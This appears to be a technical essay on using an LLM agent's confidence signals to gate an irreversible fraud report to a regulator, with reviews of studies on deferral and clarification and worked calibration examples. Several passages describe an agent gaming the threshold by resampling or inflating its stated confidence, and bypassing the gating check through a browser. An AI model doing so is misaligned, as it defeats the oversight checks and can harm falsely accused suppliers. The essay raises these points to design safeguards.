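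OpenAI's restriction on reasoning models removes the label probability at the end of a hidden chain of thought. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because Welch and colleagues found in their experiments that the model's own conclusion inflates that probability. The bigger loss is the label probability before reasoning, which Astra can't provide. With GPT-6 Sol, a developer could let the model investigate with reasoning on, then send the records it found in a new request with reasoning off. Because the new request would contain the evidence but not the hidden argument for a verdict, the label probability might be less inflated, though this would need testing.

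Hidden reasoning also rules out some of the remedies discussed earlier, because a developer can't mask the conclusion in a chain of thought or score its tokens without access to the text. Recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default, but will return a summary on request. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also offers summaries and warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may lead to suspension.

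Agreement can still be measured under all of these limits because it needs only the final verdicts. The fixed temperature of 1 even helps in estimating Claude's label probability. But the fixed top-p of 0.99 drops the least probable tokens once the rest add up to 99%. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99, every direct answer will be "yes" and agreement will be 1. This makes no difference to a threshold of 0.95, but it would affect a threshold of 0.99 or above.

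### Who can read the number, and when

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can compute every signal for their own models, including the probabilities of hidden reasoning tokens. But they don't normally learn which of a customer's suppliers committed fraud, so they can't check the signals against that customer's cases. The customer can learn the outcomes of its own investigations but may get only text from the model.

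The agent itself has access to even fewer signals. When it writes "fraud", the software passes the chosen token back to the model without its probability, so the agent can't look up that probability in the middle of a task. Any number it writes is a stated confidence, even if the agent describes it as the probability of its last token.

Software outside the agent can do more. As OpenAI explains, when a model calls a developer-defined tool, the developer's application carries out the call. If the agent calls a tool that sends a report to the regulator, the application can hold the call, ask the fraud question in separate requests, compute the signal, and then send or block the report. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the outside. An agent that controls a web browser could fill in the regulator's online form without triggering the check.

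The software also needs to control how often it asks the model for its confidence. In an earlier example, the model had a 0.6 chance of stating 95% for the same file. An agent that could ask three times and submit the highest number would reach the threshold with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

### Scoring with a second model

If the agent's model doesn't provide its probabilities, the company can give the supplier's file to an open-weight model, ask whether the payments are fraudulent and read the label probability. That probability reflects the second model's assessment of the file, not the agent's confidence. This holds even if both models come from the same provider, as when GPT-6 Sol scores a case that Astra investigated.

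Whether this matters depends on how the company wrote the rule. The formula C/(B + C) requires a probability of fraud, and the company can take it from any model whose scores it has checked against outcomes. A rule such as "report only if the agent is 95% sure" requires the agent's own confidence, which a second model can't supply.

Suppose the agent states 0.97 and the open-weight model gives 0.70. The second model's number may be lower because it accounted for the fact that software licences never produce delivery notes, or because it missed a run of invoices just below the approval limit. The company can't tell which from the gap alone. A weaker second model is more likely to miss evidence, and earlier experiments give little reason to assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

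If the second model's prompt includes the agent's report, the agent's argument can raise the probability of "yes", just as a model's own reasoning does. Giving the second model only the records avoids this, although the agent still chose which records to collect. A developer could instead have the second model score the agent's own words through prompt logprobs, but this would mostly measure how predictable the report's wording is.

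A downloaded model has the practical advantage that its parameters stay the same until the company replaces them, so a threshold the company has tested won't become unusable because a provider suddenly withdrew logprobs.

### Access by signal

The entries for named models reflect the documentation and user reports described above.

| Signal | Access it requires | Who can obtain it | Available before an irreversible act? |
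|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability without reasoning | Logprobs for "yes" and "no" | Anyone running an open-weight model; users of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and, when the feature works, Gemini 2.5 Flash; users of Claude Opus 5 by repeated sampling | Yes, with one short request, or dozens if sampled |
| Label probability after reasoning | Logprobs for a verdict that follows reasoning | The provider; anyone running an open-weight model; others only if the model reasons in its visible reply | Yes |
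| P(True) | Logprobs for "True" and "False" in a separate request | Same as for label probability without reasoning | Yes |
| Stated number | Text | Everyone, including the agent | Yes |
| Digit-weighted stated number | Logprobs for several candidate digits, and a model that writes each digit as one token | Anyone running a suitable open-weight model; customers whose interface returns the candidates | Yes |
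| Agreement on a finished file | Repeated requests | Any customer; the agent only with outside software | Yes, if the report can wait |
| Agreement between whole investigations | Repeated runs on a read-only copy of the records | A company that keeps such a copy | Yes, but only after several full runs |
| Label probability from a second model | The file and an open-weight model | Any company that can run one | Yes, but it measures the second model's view |

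## From a score to an action rule

Most of the studies above score an agent's work but don't use the score to change what the agent does next. A few teams have done this and measured whether the agent then succeeds more often.

### Passing a step to a stronger model

*ReDAct* pairs a small model with a large one. At each step, the small model reasons and then picks an action in a separate call. The software averages the negative logprobs of the action's tokens, and if the result is above a cutoff, the large model chooses the action instead. Scoring the action worked better than scoring the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.684 versus 0.616 on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had marked as right or wrong.

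To set the cutoff, the researchers ran the small model on 100 episodes and picked the value that would have led to about five large-model calls per episode. This controls how often the large model is called, but doesn't show how often the small model is wrong on the steps it handles. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, on household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid maze (MiniGrid).

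| Who chooses the action | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Large model when the score is above the cutoff | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of steps to the large model matched its performance and cost $16 instead of $45. But random deferral achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained there and 7.5 of the 9.5 on MiniGrid, so most of the improvement came from using a better model some of the time. The confidence signal added the other 3.8 and 2.0 points. These gains are small compared with the margins of error, although the signal beat random deferral in every pairing of models. On ALFWorld, the small model's uncertainty also rose as a failing attempt went on, so many deferrals came late.

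### Reflecting when confidence is low

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, used stated confidence instead. At every step, their agent writes an action, a number from 0 to 1 and an explanation of its doubts. If the number is below a cutoff, the software asks for three new proposals that address those doubts. It scores each proposed action a as

S(a) = (1/3) Σ cₖ

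where the sum runs over the proposals that chose a, and cₖ is the confidence stated in each. Suppose two proposals are to search the delivery notes, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, and the third is to email the manager, with 0.95. The search scores 0.57 and the email 0.32. A score of 0.9 is possible only if all three proposals agree.

The team chose the cutoff on validation data. A cutoff of about 0.9 gave the best tradeoff between success and computing, while 0.95 used far more computing for little gain. The method raised success over a standard agent from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Sampling several chains of thought without this trigger achieved more than half of each gain, reaching 69.5% and 37.1%.

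The paper reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Both figures are presumably percentages of all tasks, since the difference between them equals the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld.

Reflection usually raised the stated number, and often raised it more in attempts that went on to fail. This is a serious problem for the fraud rule, because if the invoice agent reflects whenever its stated number is below 0.95 and then states a new one, its weakest cases could pass on the new number. The company would have to separately check the numbers stated after reflection.

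### Asking when the request is unclear

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that calculates the probability of a tool call from the arguments the user has left open, without using any of the four signals. An argument the user has specified counts as 1, and an open one counts as 1 divided by the number of permitted values. Suppose the reporting tool needs a supplier, one of four regulators and one of five financial years, and the user has named only the supplier. Each possible call then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/5, or 0.05. Asking for the year raises this to 0.25, while asking for the regulator raises it only to 0.20, so the agent asks for the year first.

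The agent subtracts a penalty from a question's value if it has already asked about the same argument. It stops asking when the best remaining question's value is less than a set fraction of the leading call's probability. On ambiguous requests, it achieved 7–39% higher coverage with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than baselines that used prompting or other uncertainty measures. For the invoice agent, the leading call's probability would reach 1 once someone had filled in every field of the report, even if the supplier were innocent.

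An agent's confidence can be low because the request is unclear or because the action is difficult, and a single number doesn't show which. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents state two numbers, one for the request and one for the action, and ask a question when the uncertainty about the request reached a cutoff. Half of the test tasks lacked necessary details. On an ALFWorld version of the test, the F1 score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, averaged over five models. F1 falls when an agent asks needlessly or fails to ask when it needs to. The invoice agent could likewise state the probability of fraud and, separately, how complete the file is.

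In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much the best cutoff depends on the penalty for asking another question. Gemini 2.5 Flash played guessing games in which it earned 1 point for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the best simple rule was to keep asking until its stated confidence reached 0.9. At 0.10 points per question, the best cutoff was 0.5, and at 0.20 the best choice was to ask nothing.

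The alternative method estimates how much each question would improve the final decision, and the agent asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. This method scored 8.64 against 8.30 for the best simple rule at the lowest penalty, and 5.01 against 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05 points. It did worse than the best simple rule at the two highest penalties, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 and −0.96 against 0. The agent could have scored 0 by asking no questions, so the negative score means that it overestimated what its questions were worth.

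### Checking before an irreversible step

If one of these systems intervenes needlessly, it wastes some computing or a user's time. After deferring or asking, the agent can still take the original action. An outside report can't be undone, because the regulator will still know about the accusation. The gains above are therefore evidence for using scores to trigger caution, but they provide little evidence about using scores to permit an accusation.

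The reasoning behind *Value of Information* also applies to the decision to report. Suppose the probability of fraud really is 0.97, above the threshold. With a benefit of 1 for a true report and a harm of 19 for a false one, reporting now is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40. Now suppose the agent can first ask the bank to verify the shared account, and the bank confirms it for 90% of fraudulent suppliers and 10% of innocent ones. Reporting only after confirmation is worth 0.97 × 0.9 − 0.03 × 0.1 × 19 = 0.82. The check roughly doubles the expected value, even though it makes the agent miss some frauds. A rule for an irreversible step should therefore also require that no worthwhile check remains.

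Such checks may often be available. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analysed 19,022 steps in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that when information was missing, the agent could look it up in 89.1% of cases. The other 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. Fraud investigations may differ, because the people involved may have hidden or altered the records.

### Four readings of one file

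Suppose the invoice agent has finished its checks and the company's software takes all four signals from the same model and file. The readings below are invented.

| Signal | Invented reading | "At least 0.95" | "Above 0.95" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability before reasoning | 0.97 | Report | Report |
| P(True) | 0.88 | Don't report | Don't report |
| Agreement over ten chains | 9 of 10, or 0.90 | Don't report | Don't report |
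| Stated number | 0.95 | Report | Don't report |

The evidence is the same in every row, but whether the agent accuses the supplier depends on which signal the developer chose and whether a score of exactly 0.95 meets the threshold.

The wording of the threshold matters most for stated numbers because these tend to cluster on a few values, as Merdjanovska and colleagues found. If the model's stated confidence is 95% for 60 suppliers and 98% for five, "at least 95%" permits 65 reports and "above 95%" permits five. Someone drafting the rule could easily treat the two phrases as equivalent.

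For agreement, the number of samples matters more than the wording of the rule. With fewer than 20 samples, "at least 0.95" means unanimous, because even 18 of 19 is below 0.95. Suppose the model answers "fraud" for a supplier 90% of the time. That answer meets the threshold with probability 0.73 if the developer draws three samples, 0.35 with ten and 0.14 with nineteen. With twenty samples, one sample can differ, and the probability rises to 0.39. If a rule specifies 0.95 but not the number of samples, whoever writes the software decides how strict it is.

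### A cutoff for each signal

The company needs earlier cases with known outcomes to find out how reliable each reading is. Suppose it has several thousand such cases, scored with the same model and prompts. These figures are also invented.

| Signal | Reading | Share of earlier cases with this reading that were fraudulent | Reading at which the share reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability before reasoning | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
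| P(True) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Agreement over ten chains | 0.90 | 0.84 | None (0.92 at ten of ten) |
| Stated number | 0.95 | 0.78 | None (0.89 at the highest value) |

In this example, none of the readings justifies a report. P(True), which failed the original rule, is stronger evidence of fraud than either of the readings that passed. Applying the P(True) cutoff of 0.93 to the label probability would allow reports on suppliers even when fewer than 80% of them are fraudulent. Nearly all reports would be blocked if the label-probability cutoff of 0.998 were applied to P(True). Agreement and the stated number have no usable cutoff because even their highest values are not strong enough evidence to justify a report.

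The four shares differ, but all of them can be right, because each is the fraud rate in a different group of earlier cases, those that matched this supplier on one signal. None of them is the fraud rate among cases that match this supplier on all four.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu found that the calibration error of an agent's stated confidence varies widely between tasks, so a cutoff chosen for one kind of task may not work for another.

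### Combining the signals

The four raw readings average 0.925, so a rule based on the average would not permit a report. But the average is also uncalibrated and needs its own cutoff, and a very high label probability can offset a low P(True).

Converting each reading to a fraud rate first doesn't solve the problem. If the four readings were independent evidence, the developer could combine them with Bayes' rule:

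combined odds = (product of the four odds) / (base-rate odds)³.

With the shares in the table and a base rate of 23.5%, as among the 1,000 payments in the earlier example, the formula puts the probability of fraud above 99.99%. But if the readings repeat one judgement by the same model, the formula counts the same evidence four times, and the probability stays close to what a single reading gives, between 78% and 91%.

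Requiring every signal to pass its cutoff reduces false reports, but each added signal also misses more frauds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 suppliers are fraudulent, and each signal flags 80% of the fraudulent suppliers and 2% of the innocent ones. On average, one signal would flag 160 fraudulent suppliers and 16 innocent ones. If the signals err independently, requiring two would flag 128 fraudulent suppliers and fewer than one innocent supplier.

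For the opposite situation, suppose 12 of the 16 innocent suppliers that pass each signal are the same firms for every signal, such as software sellers that never produce delivery notes. Suppose also that every signal catches the 120 most obvious frauds, and each independently catches half of the other 80. Each signal alone performs as before. In this table, a true report counts as +1 and a false one as −19.

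| Rule | True reports | False reports | Missed frauds | Share of reports that are true | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 160 | 16 | 40 | 90.9% | −144 |
| Two must pass, independent errors | 128 | 0.3 | 72 | 99.8% | +122 |
| Four must pass, independent errors | 82 | Almost 0 | 118 | Almost 100% | +82 |
| Two must pass, shared errors | 140 | 12 | 60 | 92.1% | −88 |
| Four must pass, shared errors | 125 | 12 | 75 | 91.2% | −103 |

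If the signals' errors are independent, two signals are enough, and a third and fourth mostly block true reports. If the errors are shared, adding signals never brings the rule above the 95% it needs to break even, because the same 12 firms pass every time. Another document is often more useful than another signal, because a signal from the same model can't correct that model's mistaken belief about delivery notes, but one record showing that the supplier sells software could.

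The company could also use the label probability, which takes little computing, to decide which suppliers to resample. Suppose it screens every supplier with a low cutoff that passes 95% of the fraudulent suppliers and 20% of the innocent ones. It then samples ten chains for each of the 350 suppliers that pass, for a total of 3,500 chains instead of 10,000. If resampling passes suppliers at the same rates as before and its errors are independent of the first signal's, the company files 152 true reports and about three false ones. With the shared errors above, it files about 155 true reports and 13 false ones. So this method saves computing but prevents few of the false reports that come from shared errors.

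Under a unanimity rule, the software can also stop sampling as soon as one chain ends in "no fraud", because the remaining chains can't change the result. If the model is evenly split on a supplier, this takes an average of two chains instead of ten.

### The case for each signal

Label probability has strong practical advantages. It is fine-grained, so a developer can move the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.998, and a company that runs an open-weight model can store the probability and recompute it later for an auditor. However, later training can inflate the probability, and a conclusion in the preceding text can inflate it further. A developer can address much of this by measuring the probability from the records alone, before any reasoning, and correcting it with past cases. But a probability measured this way leaves out anything that only reasoning would reveal.

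P(True) tests a specific claim, and testing the opposite claim as well can expose inconsistencies that a single reading would hide. For a yes/no verdict, however, it is little more than the label probability under another prompt. Its quality has also varied widely between models, but the company only needs it to work on the one model it uses, which it can test. That test might also show that P(True) adds nothing to the label probability.

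Agreement has the best experimental support when the model reasons first, and it needs only the model's text output. It also gives a reviewer reasoning to read. If one of the ten chains ends in "no fraud" because software licences have no delivery notes, that chain may be more useful to the reviewer than the score of 0.90. The main objection is that agreement measures consistency, so the chains can be unanimous even when the evidence is weak. One response is to use agreement only as a veto, so that a dissenting chain blocks the report but unanimity alone doesn't permit one. This is a good use of agreement, but the rule still needs a probability from another source.

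Of the four signals, only a stated number directly answers the question in the rule. Every provider's interface returns it, and developers can train a model to give it by rewarding honest probabilities. But stated numbers are often too high, and an agent inclined to report can simply write 0.96. To guard against the second problem, the company can have a separate copy of the model state the number once, without seeing the agent's argument. The company can use past cases to correct the general overconfidence, but this can't separate suppliers that all received exactly 95%, because any correction gives them the same new value.

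### Using the score only to request review

Some would argue that an AI should never report a payment based on these numbers alone, and that a high score should only send the file to a person. In the earlier table of 1,000 payments, acting on scores above 0.95 led to a net loss of 150. Suppose instead that a reviewer examines every payment scored at 0.30 or higher, and that each review costs a twentieth of the benefit of a true report. The reviewer sees 400 payments, of which 205 are fraudulent. If the reviewer is always right, the company gains 205 − 20 = 185. If the reviewer misses a tenth of the frauds and accuses one in a hundred innocent suppliers, the gain is still about 127.

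At that price, review is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.05, so the cutoff moves to a part of the scale where a mistake costs little. The signal still needs to rank cases reasonably well, but it no longer matters much whether a score of 0.97 means a probability of 0.97. The company could also set the cutoff by the number of cases its reviewers can handle, as *ReDAct* did.

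Reviewers may defer to the score. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues warn that users may treat high stated confidence as a guarantee of correctness. The company can reduce this risk by hiding the number until the reviewer has written a conclusion.

The objection that the reviewer may be involved in the fraud is harder to answer. The audit committee may be independent of an employee who set up a sham supplier, but perhaps not of a chief executive who did. The company could name an outside lawyer as the reviewer for such cases. A false alarm sent to the lawyer would do much less harm than one sent to a regulator, because only the lawyer has a duty of confidentiality. But the file would still leave the company, so this step needs its own estimate of harm and benefit, and its own cutoff.
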